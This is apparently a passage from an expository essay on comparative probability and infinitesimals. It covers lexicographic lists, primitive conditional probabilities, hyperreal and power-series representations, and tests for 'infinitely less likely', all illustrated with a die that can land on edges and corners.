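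Incomplete lists also make it harder to tell a strict judgement from a missing one. If the agent has said that A ≽ B but not that B ≽ A, she may think A more likely, or she may have no view about whether they are equally likely. Recording ≽ and ≻ separately is safer. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski 2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for one probability measure on a finite space to fit both records.

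### Less likely than every arc

The five-state ranking can't be represented by numerical probabilities of any kind. Some other rankings can be, but not by real numbers. Suppose a spinner can stop at any point on a circle. An agent judges that stopping exactly at the top is more likely than the impossible event, because it could happen, but less likely than stopping in any given arc, however short. If the circle is divided into n arcs, at least one has a probability of 1/n or less, so the top point's probability can be no more than 1/n. This holds for every n, so if the point's probability is a real number, it must be zero. The point would then tie with the impossible event, contradicting the agent's first judgement. An infinitesimal probability fits both judgements.

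Her ranking violates the Archimedean condition, since no finite number of points adds up to an arc, but it needn't violate Scott's condition. Fishburn's *Weak Comparative Probability on Infinite Sets* (1975) gives axioms that guarantee a real-valued probability that is higher for A than for B whenever A ≻ B. They include both a cancellation condition and an Archimedean one, and the spinner shows why cancellation alone isn't enough.

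Whenever the real-valued uniform distribution on the circle gives one event a higher probability than another, the agent thinks that event more likely. *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* (Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues, 2024) describes such a distribution as almost agreeing with her ranking. The distribution only loses distinctions, by giving zero both to the top point and to the impossible event.

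Capotorti and colleagues discuss a similar ranking of sets of natural numbers. It ranks finite sets by size, so {1, 2} is more likely than {7}. Sets that leave out only finitely many numbers rank above all finite sets, and the fewer they leave out, the higher they rank. Since all single numbers are equally likely and there are infinitely many, a real-valued probability must give each number, and therefore every finite set, zero. Giving each number the same infinitesimal probability ε fits the whole ranking, with {1, 2} at 2ε and the set of everything except 7 at 1 − ε.

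A more general result builds on Narens's *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability* (1974) and uses hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinitesimals. There is a hyperreal-valued probability that fits a list of comparisons and is positive for every possible event if and only if each finite part of the list passes the betting test, with the added requirement about the smallest events. So if infinitesimals can't represent a ranking, some finite set of its comparisons is incoherent. An Archimedean failure, however, only shows up across infinitely many comparisons. For example, we can rule out a positive real probability for the spinner's exact point only if the point is less likely than infinitely many shorter and shorter arcs.

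### Why the die needs more than a ranking

Comparisons of events never require infinitesimals when the state space is finite. There are finitely many events and so finitely many inequalities between their probabilities. If these inequalities had no real solution, some whole-number combination of them would give a contradiction, and the same contradiction would rule out solutions with infinitesimals. So whenever the inequalities have a solution with infinitesimals, they also have a real one. Capotorti and colleagues get the same result from the transfer principle, by which elementary algebraic statements are true of the hyperreals exactly when they are true of the reals. Their version also preserves regularity, since the real probabilities are positive wherever the hyperreal ones were.

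The die makes this vivid. Suppose again that the edges together have an infinitesimal probability ε and the corners together have ε². To compare two events, we count their faces. If they have equally many, we count their edges, and if those are also equal, their corners. Now let ε be an ordinary positive number instead. We get the same ranking as long as one edge is more likely than all eight corners together and one face is more likely than all the edges and corners together. These conditions are

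ε/12 > ε² and (1 − ε − ε²)/6 > ε + ε²,

and any ε below 1/12 satisfies both. An agent who gives the edges a total probability of 5% and the corners 0.25% therefore ranks all 67 million events exactly as an agent does who thinks edges infinitely less likely than faces, and corners infinitely less likely than edges. If all we have is the ranking, we can't tell which agent we are dealing with.

This is an extreme case of a common situation. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) notes that if one measure fits a ranking of finitely many events, a whole class of measures does. To learn whether the agent thinks edges are infinitely unlikely, we have to ask her for something other than a ranking of events.

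### Comparing likelihoods under different conditions

We could ask her whether A given B is at least as likely as C given D, a form of judgement Koopman studied. *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle* (Mayo-Wilson and Saraf, 2020) uses axioms for these judgements from a standard work on measurement. The axioms again require a complete and transitive order. They also require that nothing is more likely than B given B, and that "A and B" given B is exactly as likely as A given B. A version of additivity lets us combine comparisons of events that can't occur together.

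Another axiom is a comparative version of the multiplication rule for probabilities. Suppose C is part of B and B is part of A, and C′ is part of B′ and B′ is part of A′. If B given A is at least as likely as B′ given A′, and C given B is at least as likely as C′ given B′, then C given A must be at least as likely as C′ given A′. With numerical probabilities, this would follow from P(C given A) = P(B given A) × P(C given B). The system has no Archimedean axiom, so it allows infinitely small likelihoods.

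But the system is no use to an agent who thinks an edge landing is no more likely than ∅, because Mayo-Wilson and Saraf, like the ratio formula, leave comparisons undefined when the condition is null. To model this agent, we have to allow every possible event as a condition. James Hawthorne has developed axioms for conditional comparisons that allow null conditions and can be represented by Popper functions.

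The agent can then make two judgements that no single real-valued measure can accommodate through the ratio formula:

- Given that the die lands on a face or an edge, "edge" is no more likely than the impossible event.
- Given that it lands on an edge, each particular edge is more likely than the impossible event.

The first requires the edges to have probability zero, and the second requires that probability to be positive. A primitive conditional probability function can satisfy both, with values of 0 and 1/12. Infinitesimal probabilities can too, if we compare only the standard part of each ratio, which is the real number infinitely close to it. The probability of an edge given a face or an edge is then ε/(1 − ε²), whose standard part is 0.

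The first judgement makes a possible event only as likely as an impossible one, and an agent who cares about regularity may refuse to make it and say instead that an edge is more likely than the impossible event under every condition that allows an edge. In that case, conditional comparisons on a finite state space don't require infinitesimals either. Comparisons under the same condition H add nothing to unconditional ones, because Capotorti and colleagues show that A given H is at least as likely as B given H exactly when "A and H" is at least as likely as "B and H". Comparisons under different conditions do add information. In an example from Ibeling and colleagues, B must have probability 1/√2 if "A and B" is exactly as likely as not and A given B is exactly as likely as B, whereas unconditional comparisons never force a probability to be irrational. But on a finite space these comparisons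 still amount to finitely many polynomial inequalities, and by the transfer principle, if positive infinitesimal probabilities satisfy them, so do some positive real ones.

Conditional comparisons also have a computational drawback. Ibeling and colleagues show that deciding whether any probabilities fit a set of conditional comparisons is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Computer scientists conjecture that this is harder than the corresponding problem for plain comparisons.

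An agent who insists on regularity can still reveal that she thinks edges infinitely unlikely, if we ask her about gambles. If utility equals dollars and she prefers $1 on face 1 to $N on any edge, however large N is, then

N × P(edge) < P(face 1) for N = 1, 2, 3, and so on.

Comparisons between gambles give infinitely many inequalities even when there are only 26 states, so the result for plain comparisons between events doesn't apply to them. Blume and colleagues base their representation theorem on comparisons between gambles. We could also get infinitely many inequalities from plain events by asking, for every N, whether landing on an edge is less likely than landing on face 1 and then tossing N heads in a row, but the coin tosses would make the state space infinite.

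## Telling when one event is infinitely less likely than another

We can ask an agent about prizes, preferences or conditional probabilities to find out whether she thinks an edge landing is infinitely less likely than a face landing, or merely very unlikely. The prize and conditional probability tests always agree, and the preference test is stricter. In each test, A and B are events that can't both occur, and we want to know whether B is infinitely less likely than A.

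### Prizes, preferences and conditional probabilities

The prize test extends the earlier question about dollars on an edge to any two events. We let the agent choose between a prize of 1 if A occurs and a prize of n if B occurs. If she prefers the bet on A for every whole number n, B is infinitely less likely than A, and the ratio P(B)/P(A) is either zero or infinitesimal. To find out which, we can offer her a choice between a prize on B and nothing, and she will be indifferent if B is Savage-null.

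The prizes have to be amounts of utility. An agent who sees little difference between ten million dollars and ten billion might turn down a bet on an edge however much money it offered, even though she gives edges a positive real probability. We can avoid this problem by shrinking the bet on A instead of enlarging the one on B. If B is infinitely less likely than A, then for every n she prefers a 1/n chance of some prize if A occurs to the same prize for certain if B occurs. Blume and colleagues allow such acts, because an act in their theory can yield a lottery in each state.

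Any finite number of answers is consistent with a small enough real probability for B, so the modeller at some point has to rely on the agent's own statement that she would always refuse the bet on B.

Blume and colleagues define their test in terms of preferences. Suppose an agent prefers act x to act y given A. We change what the two acts yield on B and ask which she prefers given "A or B". The pair A and B passes the preference test if she still prefers x, whichever acts we started with and whatever we changed. For example, an agent who prefers $1 on face 1 to nothing, given that the die lands on a face, should still prefer it even if the other option now pays a fortune on every edge. But if she is indifferent between x and y given A, a change on B can make her prefer one of them. If B were Savage-null, she would stay indifferent after the change.

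Under the conditional test, which Coletti and Scozzafava credit to de Finetti, B is infinitely less likely than A when P(B given A or B) = 0. With a ranked list of probability measures, we apply the test to the first measure that gives "A or B" a positive probability. With infinitesimals, we require only that the standard part of this conditional probability be zero.

The prize test and the conditional test are equivalent. Let r be P(B)/P(A). Since A and B can't both occur,

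P(B given A or B) = r/(1 + r),

which is less than 1/(n + 1) exactly when r is less than 1/n. So if either quantity is smaller than every fraction 1/n, the other is too.

Any pair that passes the preference test also passes the prize test, as long as A isn't Savage-null. To see why, let x pay 1 on A and y pay nothing, then add a prize of n on B to y. The converse fails, as Blume and colleagues show with a coin that can land heads, tails or on its edge. The first measure on the agent's list gives heads and tails 1/2 each, and the second gives heads and the edge 1/2 each. In infinitesimal terms, heads has probability 1/2, tails (1 − ε)/2 and the edge ε/2. The agent thinks heads is more likely than tails by exactly the probability of the edge.

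| Act | Heads | Tails | Edge | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − ε/2 |
| y with a prize on the edge | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 + ε/2 |

She prefers x to y given heads or tails, but a prize of 2 on the edge reverses her preference. So "heads or tails" fails the preference test against the edge. It passes the other two tests because the first measure gives the edge probability zero. Oddly, heads alone and tails alone each pass the preference test against the edge.

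This problem arises because heads gets positive probability from both measures. If each state instead gets positive probability from only one measure on the list, we can sort the states into tiers, like the die's faces, edges and corners. Blume and colleagues show that A then passes the preference test against B exactly when every state in A is in a higher tier than every state in B. So if heads and tails each pass, "heads or tails" must pass too.

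Sometimes we can create such tiers by splitting a state. For example, the agent might suspect that someone is tossing the coin dishonestly, so that it always lands heads. Honest heads and tails then form the first tier, and dishonest heads and the edge form the second. But if nobody can tell honest heads from dishonest heads, nobody can bet on the difference, and we can't infer the agent's separate probabilities for them from her preferences.

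Even with tiers, the preference test is stricter than the others. Let A be "face 1 or a particular corner" and let B be a particular edge. Given A, the agent prefers $1 on the corner to nothing, but her preference reverses if $1 on the edge is added to the second option. She would still rather bet on A than on B at any odds, so the prize and conditional tests seem to be better guides to likelihood. The preference test checks whether B could ever overturn a preference the agent already has given A. When A and B are single states, all three tests agree.

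### A rule that "more likely" breaks

If A is infinitely more likely than B and infinitely more likely than C, it is infinitely more likely than "B or C". To prove this, pick any n. P(B)/P(A) and P(C)/P(A) are both smaller than every fraction of the form 1/m, so they are both smaller than 1/(2n). Therefore

P(B or C)/P(A) ≤ P(B)/P(A) + P(C)/P(A) < 1/(2n) + 1/(2n) = 1/n.

Since n could have been any whole number, P(B or C)/P(A) is also smaller than every such fraction.

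The rule also holds for primitive conditional probabilities. By the multiplication rule, P(B given "A, B or C") equals P(B given "A or B") times P("A or B" given "A, B or C"). The first factor is zero, so the product is zero. P(C given "A, B or C") is zero for the same reason, and adding the two shows that P("B or C" given "A, B or C") is also zero.

This rule doesn't hold for "more likely". With a fair six-sided die, {1, 2} is more likely than each of {3}, {4} and {5}, but only as likely as {3, 4} and less likely than {3, 4, 5}.

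We can extend the rule to any finite number of events by applying it repeatedly. One face of the die that can land on an edge is infinitely more likely than all twenty edges and corners together, and would be even if there were a million of them. The rule doesn't extend to infinitely many events. On the spinner, each exact stopping point is infinitely less likely than the arc from twelve o'clock to one o'clock, but the points outside that arc are together eleven times as likely as the arc.

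### Ordering worlds

David Lewis used a relation that obeys the union rule in his 1973 study of conditionals such as "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". He began with an ordering of possible worlds, which correspond to the states here. *Defining Relative Likelihood in Partially-Ordered Preferential Structures* (Halpern, 1997) treats the ordering as one of likelihood and uses it to compare sets of worlds. When there are finitely many worlds, a nonempty set U is more likely than V if every world in V has a more likely world in U.

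A similar rule for "at least as likely" violated de Finetti's additivity axiom, because it made face 1 as likely as "face 1 or face 2". Lewis's rule works much better as a rule for "infinitely more likely". Suppose we order the die's 26 states by tier. U then counts as infinitely more likely than V exactly when the best state in U is in a higher tier than the best state in V. For events that can't both occur, this is equivalent to V having probability zero given "U or V". "Face 1 or face 2" isn't infinitely more likely than face 1, so the rule is right to rank them equally.

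Halpern suggests reading the relation as "much more likely", because no number of less likely worlds can together outweigh a more likely one. He also admits that our intuitions about extending likelihood from worlds to sets aren't well developed, and that other definitions look reasonable. He chose this one mainly for its connection with default reasoning.

In default reasoning, people draw conclusions that typically hold and withdraw them when they learn of an exception. "Birds fly" is true by default if a flying bird is more likely, in Lewis's sense, than a bird that doesn't fly. Suppose penguins that don't fly are in a lower tier than ordinary flying birds, and flying penguins in a lower tier still. An agent who hears only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies. If she then hears that Tweety is a penguin, she concludes that Tweety doesn't fly, and she can still keep the default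 about birds.

The union rule lets us combine defaults. If birds typically fly and typically build nests, then a bird that doesn't fly is infinitely unlikely, and so is one that doesn't build nests. By the union rule, a bird that lacks either habit is infinitely unlikely too, so birds typically do both. This reasoning fails if "typically" only means "more likely than not". A fair die will probably land on 3 or more, and it will probably land on 4 or less, but it probably won't land on 3 or 4.

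In 1990, Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor identified a set of properties that they took to be the core of default reasoning. Halpern and Nir Friedman later proved that defaults defined from a likelihood ordering have these properties exactly when the ordering obeys the following rule, at least for sets that don't overlap:

If "U or V" is more likely than W, and "U or W" is more likely than V, then U is more likely than "V or W".

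With tiers, this rule holds because the best state of all can't be in W or V and so must be in U. The rule fails for ordinary likelihood. On a fair die, for example, {1, 2} is more likely than {3} and {1, 3} is more likely than {2}, but {1} is less likely than {2, 3}.

If the agent can compare every pair of worlds, the union rule already implies this stronger rule. If she can't, the definition of "more likely" matters. Halpern counts U as more likely than V only if, for each world in V, U contains a strictly more likely world. Suppose we instead called U more likely than V whenever U is at least as likely as V and the reverse doesn't hold. If she has no view about which of two worlds, w₁ and w₂, is more likely, then {w₁, w₂} would be more likely than {w₁} and more likely than {w₂}, so by the union rule it would be more likely than itself.

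Some numerical systems also obey the union rule. Possibility measures, for instance, give each world a number between 0 and 1 and give a finite set the highest number among its worlds. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions obey the rule for a similar reason.

None of these systems records the odds within a tier. In Lewis's ordering, neither "any face" nor "face 1" is more likely than the other, even though the agent thinks "any face" is six times as likely. She needs both the tiers and the odds to bet on the die, and we can learn both by asking her to compare gambles.

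### Coherent comparisons of gambles

A gamble assigns an amount of utility to each state. We write f ≽ g if the agent is willing to trade g for f. De Finetti assumed that every gamble has a price, a sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. The die agent has no price for a ticket that pays $1 on any edge. She would rather have the ticket than nothing, so zero is too low, but any positive amount is too high. In a similar example from Blume and colleagues, the agent chooses between $v on face 1 and $1 on "face 2 or any edge". She prefers the bet on face 1 if v is more than 1 and the other bet otherwise, so no value of v makes her indifferent.

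Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, do without prices and allow the agent to leave gambles uncompared. They require only that her comparisons be coherent, in a sense that Pedersen had set out in 2014. Suppose she accepts the swaps f₁ ≽ g₁, ..., fₙ ≽ gₙ. We choose positive real numbers c₁, ..., cₙ and have her make each swap on that scale, giving up cᵢgᵢ for cᵢfᵢ. Her comparisons are incoherent if we can choose the swaps and scales so that

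c₁g₁ + ... + cₙgₙ ≥ c₁f₁ + ... + cₙfₙ in every state,

and at least one of these is also true:

- What she gave up is strictly better than what she got in at least one state.
- For at least one of the swaps, she isn't willing to make the reverse swap.

A series of swaps should leave her with a better total in at least one state, unless her total is the same as before in every state and she was indifferent about every swap. When the gambles are simple bets on events and the totals before and after are equal, this requirement is close to Scott's condition on balanced lists.

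Assume again that utility equals dollars. An agent has incoherent preferences if she prefers $1 on face 1 to $1,000 on a particular edge, and also prefers $500 on that edge to 60 cents on face 1. If she trades once on the first preference and twice on the second, she gives up $1,000 on the edge and $1.20 on face 1, and she gets $1,000 on the edge and $1 on face 1. She is 20 cents worse off if the die lands on face 1 and no better off anywhere else.

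Suppose an agent prefers $1 on face 1 to $N on the edge for every whole number N, and prefers $1 on the edge to nothing. We can show that she is coherent without using infinitesimals. Any incoherence would involve only finitely many of her preferences, so there would be a largest edge prize among them, $M. If we give face 1 a positive real probability p and the edge a positive probability smaller than p/M, every trade based on those preferences raises her expected utility. What she gave up therefore can't be at least as good in every state as what she got.

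By this criterion the agent of the standard theory is incoherent, because she is willing to swap a bet on "face 1 or any edge" for a bet on face 1, which can leave her worse off but never better off. De Finetti's more lenient criterion replaces the first of the two conditions above with the requirement that she lose at least some fixed amount in every state. She is not incoherent by his criterion, because she loses nothing if the die lands on a face.

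Pedersen and Alexander's results hold for either version, and for one in between. So a reader who is willing to give some possible events probability zero can accept their theory and keep the lenient criterion. The requirement to respect weak dominance is what rules out zero, and someone who doubts that requirement will need an argument for it from elsewhere.

It matters that the scales can be any positive real numbers. In one of Pedersen and Alexander's examples, the states are the positive rational numbers q. Using √2 as the irrational number in their example, the two gambles are:

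- g₁ pays (q + √2)/(2√2 q) if q is less than √2, and loses the same amount if q is greater.
- g₂ loses 1 if q is less than √2, and pays 1 if q is greater.

The agent thinks each gamble is worse than nothing. For any rational r, r units of g₁ with one unit of g₂ lose in the state q = r, so her judgements look defensible. But √2 units of g₁ with one unit of g₂ pay |q − √2|/(2q), which is positive in every state. If we could use only rational multiples of the gambles, we could never show that she turns down a certain gain.

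### From gambles to power series

Suppose the agent has compared every pair of gambles in a linear space, which is a set of gambles that also contains all their sums and real multiples. Suppose too that the space includes all sure amounts and that her ranking is transitive. Using the criterion that respects weak dominance, Pedersen and Alexander prove that she is coherent if and only if there is a function E that gives each gamble a value in some ordered field containing the real numbers, and that satisfies these conditions:

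- E(f) ≥ E(g) exactly when f ≽ g.
- A sure 1 has the value 1.
- E(rf + sg) = rE(f) + sE(g) for all real numbers r and s.
- E(f) > E(g) whenever f weakly dominates g.

An ordered field is a number system with the usual rules for arithmetic and for comparing sizes. The probability of an event is the value of a gamble that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. If the event is possible, this gamble weakly dominates getting nothing, so the event has a positive probability. We can therefore use the ratio formula to condition on any possible event.

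To prove one direction, suppose such a function exists. Every swap the agent accepts then keeps the value the same or raises it, so no series of swaps can take her to a dominated total. For the other direction, Pedersen and Alexander treat gambles as the same if the agent is indifferent between them, then sort what remains by order of magnitude. A gamble u is infinitesimal relative to v if n|u| < |v| for every n, where |u| is whichever of u and −u the agent values more. This is the prize test applied to gambles in general. Two gambles have the same order of magnitude if neither is infinitesimal relative to the other. Pedersen and Alexander assign each order of magnitude its own power of an infinitesimal ε, with ε⁰ = 1 for sure amounts. They then use a theorem of Hans Hahn's to write each gamble's value as a series of real multiples of these powers, such as a + bε + cε².

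For the die, let F be a gamble's average payoff over the six faces, D its average over the twelve edges and C its average over the eight corners. If the edges together have probability ε and the corners ε², the gamble's value is

F(1 − ε − ε²) + Dε + Cε² = F + (D − F)ε + (C − F)ε².

| Gamble | F | D | C | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 on face 1 or any edge | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 + (5/6)ε − (1/6)ε² |
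| $1 on face 1 or any corner | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 − (1/6)ε + (5/6)ε² |
| $1 on face 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 − (1/6)ε − (1/6)ε² |
| $1 million on any edge | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000ε |

To compare two series, we find the first power of ε at which their coefficients differ, and the series with the larger coefficient there is greater. The first three gambles have the same first coefficient, 1/6. Of these, the bet that includes the edges ranks highest because it has the largest coefficient of ε, and the coefficient of ε² separates the other two. The million-dollar ticket comes last because its first coefficient is zero. This is the same as comparing averages over the faces, then over the edges, then over the corners, so the series ranks gambles exactly as the ranked list does.

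We can also multiply and divide series. The probability of an edge, given a face or an edge, is

ε/(1 − ε²) = ε + ε³ + ε⁵ + ...

The series never ends, but it doesn't have to converge, because we never replace ε with a number and add up the terms. This is what "formal" means in "formal power series". Even 1 + ε + 2ε² + 6ε³ + ..., whose coefficients are factorials, is a valid value. Any nonempty set of the exponents that appear in a series must have a smallest member, so two different series always have a first term where they differ.

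The lowest power of ε in an event's probability shows its tier. B is infinitely less likely than A exactly when the lowest power in P(B) is higher than the lowest power in P(A). This gives the union rule, which says that if B and C are both infinitely less likely than A, so is the event "B or C". If B and C don't overlap, P(B or C) is the sum of two series with positive leading coefficients. The leading terms can't cancel, so the lowest power in the sum is the lower of the two series' lowest powers, which is still higher than A's.

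The exponents needn't be whole numbers. An agent who thinks some outcome infinitely less likely than a face but infinitely more likely than an edge could give it a probability of √ε. Negative exponents stand for infinitely large values, which can arise because Pedersen and Alexander put no upper limit on a gamble's payoffs. If no gamble is infinitesimal relative to another, the only exponent needed is zero, and all the values are ordinary real numbers.

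Pedersen and Alexander can also choose the series so that cutting any of them short gives the value of some other gamble. If we drop everything from ε onward in the table, the first three gambles are each worth 1/6, which is their ordinary expected utility and the value of a sure 1/6. If we keep the ε terms and drop only ε², we model an agent who considers edges but ignores corners.

### Filling in missing comparisons

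The theorem about E applies only to agents who have compared every pair of gambles in a linear space, and no real agent has done this. But Pedersen and Alexander also prove that any coherent set of comparisons, however incomplete, can be extended to a complete and coherent ranking of any larger set of gambles, including the set of all gambles. Together, the results imply that if an agent's few comparisons are coherent, at least one assignment of power series agrees with all of them.

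An agent's judgements usually have many coherent extensions. Suppose the agent has compared gambles on faces and edges but has never thought about corners. One extension gives each corner probability ε²/8. Another makes a corner exactly as likely as an edge, and a third makes it infinitely more likely than an edge, with probability √ε. Respecting weak dominance rules out only a probability of zero. If the modeller picks one of these extensions, its predictions about corners come from the modeller's choice. Only comparisons that hold in every coherent extension follow from the agent's own judgements.

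It may also be impossible to write down a complete ranking. Proofs of this kind typically extend the ranking one gamble at a time and then apply Zorn's lemma, a principle equivalent to the axiom of choice. The lemma guarantees that a complete ranking exists but doesn't give a way to construct it.

In one application, the agent ranks only the individual states, however many there are. Pedersen and Alexander show that every complete and transitive ranking of this kind is coherent, so some probability with values in an ordered field fits it. Real-valued probabilities can't always fit such a ranking, because it can have more levels than there are real numbers. But they are enough when there are finitely many states, so a ranking of the die's states doesn't determine whether the gaps between tiers are infinite. Lewis's rule for comparing sets adds the assumption that they are.

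*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) gives a parallel result for gambles that an agent finds desirable, meaning that she would rather have them than nothing. She can extend a partial list of desirable gambles to a coherent set if and only if no combination of gambles on the list leaves her with something to lose and nothing to gain, a condition called avoiding partial loss. A coherent set forms a cone, so adding two desirable gambles, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another desirable gamble.

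Infinitesimal differences show up on the border of this cone. The die agent accepts a ticket that pays $1 on an edge, but she refuses it if it also costs her any amount, however small, when the die lands on a face. So the ticket is desirable but has undesirable gambles arbitrarily close to it, which puts it on the border. A gamble lies in the interior only if its average payoff over the faces is positive, so a model that kept only the interior would lose every preference that depends on the edges or corners.

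## Choosing among three ways to write the probabilities

We can write the die agent's probabilities as a ranked list of measures, as a function that gives conditional probabilities directly, or as a single measure with infinitesimal values. For the die, all three give the same beliefs after any evidence, and we can translate each into the others. They stop being equivalent when one state is only infinitesimally more likely than another, or when there are infinitely many states.

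### The definitions

A lexicographic probability system is an ordered list of probability measures μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, ... on the same events. An agent compares two acts by the first measure under which their expected utilities differ, and prefers the act with the higher expected utility under that measure. With infinitely many states, the list may need further measures after all those numbered 1, 2, 3, .... Halpern allows this as long as every nonempty set of positions has an earliest member, so that if two acts differ anywhere in the list, there is a first measure under which they differ.

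A primitive conditional probability is a function that gives P(V given U) for every event V and every U in some collection of conditions. It obeys three rules:

- P(U given U) = 1.
- If V and W can't both occur, P(V or W given U) = P(V given U) + P(W given U).
- If V is part of X and X is part of U, P(V given U) = P(V given X) × P(X given U).

The third is the chain rule. When P(X given U) is positive, dividing by it gives the ratio formula. When it is zero, as it is for an edge landing given any landing, the ratio formula is undefined, but the function can still have a value. The rule still constrains how the probabilities of the edges relate to each other. The probability of one edge, given an edge landing, must equal its probability given a particular pair of edges containing that edge, times the probability of that pair given an edge landing: 1/12 = 1/2 × 1/6.

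Halpern's definition of a Popper space adds two requirements on which events can be conditions. If U is a condition, every event that contains U must be one too. If V has positive probability given U, then "V and U" must also be a condition. The die example meets both requirements because every possible event is a condition.

The remaining form is a single additive measure ν with values in an ordered field that contains the real numbers and infinitesimals. *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games* (Hammond 1992) uses the smallest such field, which consists of ratios of polynomials in one infinitesimal ε, such as (1 + 2ε)/(3 − ε²). A modeller can calculate in this field with school algebra, without using the full hyperreal numbers.

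Now let μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ be the uniform measures on the faces, edges and corners. The list (μ₁, μ₂, μ₃) is the die in the first form. In the infinitesimal form, it is

ν = (1 − ε − ε²)μ₁ + εμ₂ + ε²μ₃.

Hammond would instead divide μ₁ + εμ₂ + ε²μ₃ by 1 + ε + ε², so each face gets 1/6 divided by that total. The two versions differ by infinitesimal amounts and rank all bets with real-valued payoffs the same way.

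Three facts determine the whole conditional form, although it looks much longer because it has more than 67 million conditions. Each face has probability 1/6 given any landing, each edge has probability 1/12 given a landing on an edge or corner, and each corner has probability 1/8 given a landing on a corner.

### Translating step by step

To get P(V given U) from a ranked list, we find the first measure that gives U a positive probability and apply the ratio formula to that measure. Suppose the agent hears that the die landed on edge 1, edge 2 or a corner. The first measure gives this event zero and the second gives it 2/12. Edge 1 therefore gets (1/12)/(2/12) = 1/2, and the corners get zero.

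The odds within a tier needn't be equal. In *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) describe an agent with a sequence of probability measures for a coin toss. The first gives heads and tails 1/2 each. The second gives 7/8 to landing on the thick part of the edge and 1/8 to landing on a part that has worn thin. The third divides its probability between two marked spots. If the agent hears that the coin landed on the thin part or on a marked spot, she becomes certain it was the thin part, even though the second measure gave that only 1/8.

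To go back from conditional probabilities to a list, we remove the support of each measure in turn. The support is the set of states to which the measure gives positive probability. For the die, the steps are:

1. Take the probabilities given any landing. They are 1/6 for each face and zero elsewhere, so this is μ₁. Remove the faces.
2. Take the probabilities given one of the remaining 20 states. They are 1/12 for each edge and zero for each corner, so this is μ₂. Remove the edges.
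3. Take the probabilities given one of the remaining 8 states. They are 1/8 for each corner, so this is μ₃. Nothing remains, and we stop.

Each step removes at least one state, so the procedure must end if there are finitely many states. Dominiak and colleagues prove that we can recover every original conditional probability from the resulting list.

Getting from infinitesimals to conditional probabilities takes one step. We apply the ratio formula to ν and keep the standard part of the answer.

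We can also recover a list from infinitesimals directly. The standard parts of ν give μ₁. We then subtract the largest multiple of μ₁ that leaves no state with a negative amount, which for the die is (1 − ε − ε²)μ₁. This leaves ε/12 on each edge and ε²/8 on each corner. Dividing by the remaining total, ε + ε², and taking standard parts again gives 1/12 for each edge and zero for each corner, which is μ₂. Subtracting εμ₂ leaves only the corner amounts, which give μ₃ when divided by their total.

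Hammond adds a fourth form, taken from the economist Andrew McLennan. It records the logarithm of the odds between each pair of states and allows the values +∞ and −∞. For a face against an edge the value is +∞, and for two edges it is ln 1 = 0. For any three states, the log odds of the first against the second, the second against the third and the third against the first must add up to zero. Hammond counts this condition as met if both +∞ and −∞ appear in the sum. States with finite log odds between them belong to the same tier. To find a state's probability within its tier, we add up the odds of every state in the tier against it, including itself, and take the reciprocal. For the thin part of the coin's edge, this is 1/(7 + 1) = 1/8.

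Hammond proves that, for finitely many states, four forms carry the same information: conditional probabilities that allow every possible event as a condition, ranked lists whose supports don't overlap, log odds, and infinitesimal probabilities in which each state has a single power of ε above the common denominator. This helps anyone who has to question an agent, because the odds for the die's only 325 pairs of states determine her probabilities under all 67 million conditions.

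It matters that large events are among the conditions. Halpern gives an example with four states in which the agent has probabilities only given pairs:

- Given state 1 or 2, they are equally likely.
- Given state 3 or 4, they are equally likely.
- Given state 1 or 3, state 3 is twice as likely.
- Given state 2 or 4, state 2 is twice as likely.

State 3 is then twice as likely as state 1, which is as likely as state 2, which is twice as likely as state 4, which is as likely as state 3. So state 3 would have to be four times as likely as itself. Neither a ranked list nor infinitesimals can produce these numbers. Yet the numbers break none of the three rules, because no pair contains another, so the chain rule places no constraint on them. If "any of the four states" were also a condition, the chain rule would exclude these numbers. A modeller who asks only about the evidence an agent expects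 to see should therefore check the answers for loops like this one.

### One state slightly more likely than another

Hammond's equivalence requires supports that don't overlap. Halpern shows what happens without that requirement in an example with just two states. The first measure gives each state 1/2, and the second gives state 1 everything:

μ₁ = (1/2, 1/2) and μ₂ = (1, 0).

The earlier agent who suspected a dishonest coin toss would have this list if she ignored the edge. We offer her one bet that pays 1 in state 1 and another that pays r in state 2.

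| Bet | Expected utility under μ₁ | Expected utility under μ₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in state 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 in state 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| r in state 2, with r > 1 | r/2 | 0 |

If r is 1, the bets tie under the first measure, and the second measure favors the bet on state 1. If r is any real number above 1, even 1.000001, the first measure already favors the bet on state 2. So when r is 1, she prefers the bet on state 1, but by less than any positive real amount. Assigning the states probabilities (1 + ε)/2 and (1 − ε)/2, where ε is a positive infinitesimal, gives the same preferences.

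No primitive conditional probability can express this. With two states, the only informative number is p, the probability of state 1 given that one of the two occurs. If p is 1/2, the states are equally probable and the agent has no reason to prefer either. If p is greater than 1/2, the agent should still prefer state 1 when r is slightly above 1, because p > (1 − p)r whenever r < p/(1 − p). Halpern adds that no other way of defining expected value from a conditional probability function would help.

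Removing supports shows where the information is lost. The support of μ₁ contains both states, so removing it leaves no states, and we never reach μ₂. In general, a conditional probability depends only on the first measure that gives the condition a positive probability. The probabilities that a later measure assigns to states in an earlier measure's support therefore never affect it.

When supports overlap, different lists can also produce the same ranking of bets. For example, we could replace μ₂ with (3/4, 1/4), or any other measure that favors state 1, without changing how the agent ranks the bets. Halpern proves that two lists, each with supports that don't overlap, must be identical if they produce the same ranking of all bets. So a modeller who can arrange the states in separate tiers can in principle recover the whole list from the agent's choices.

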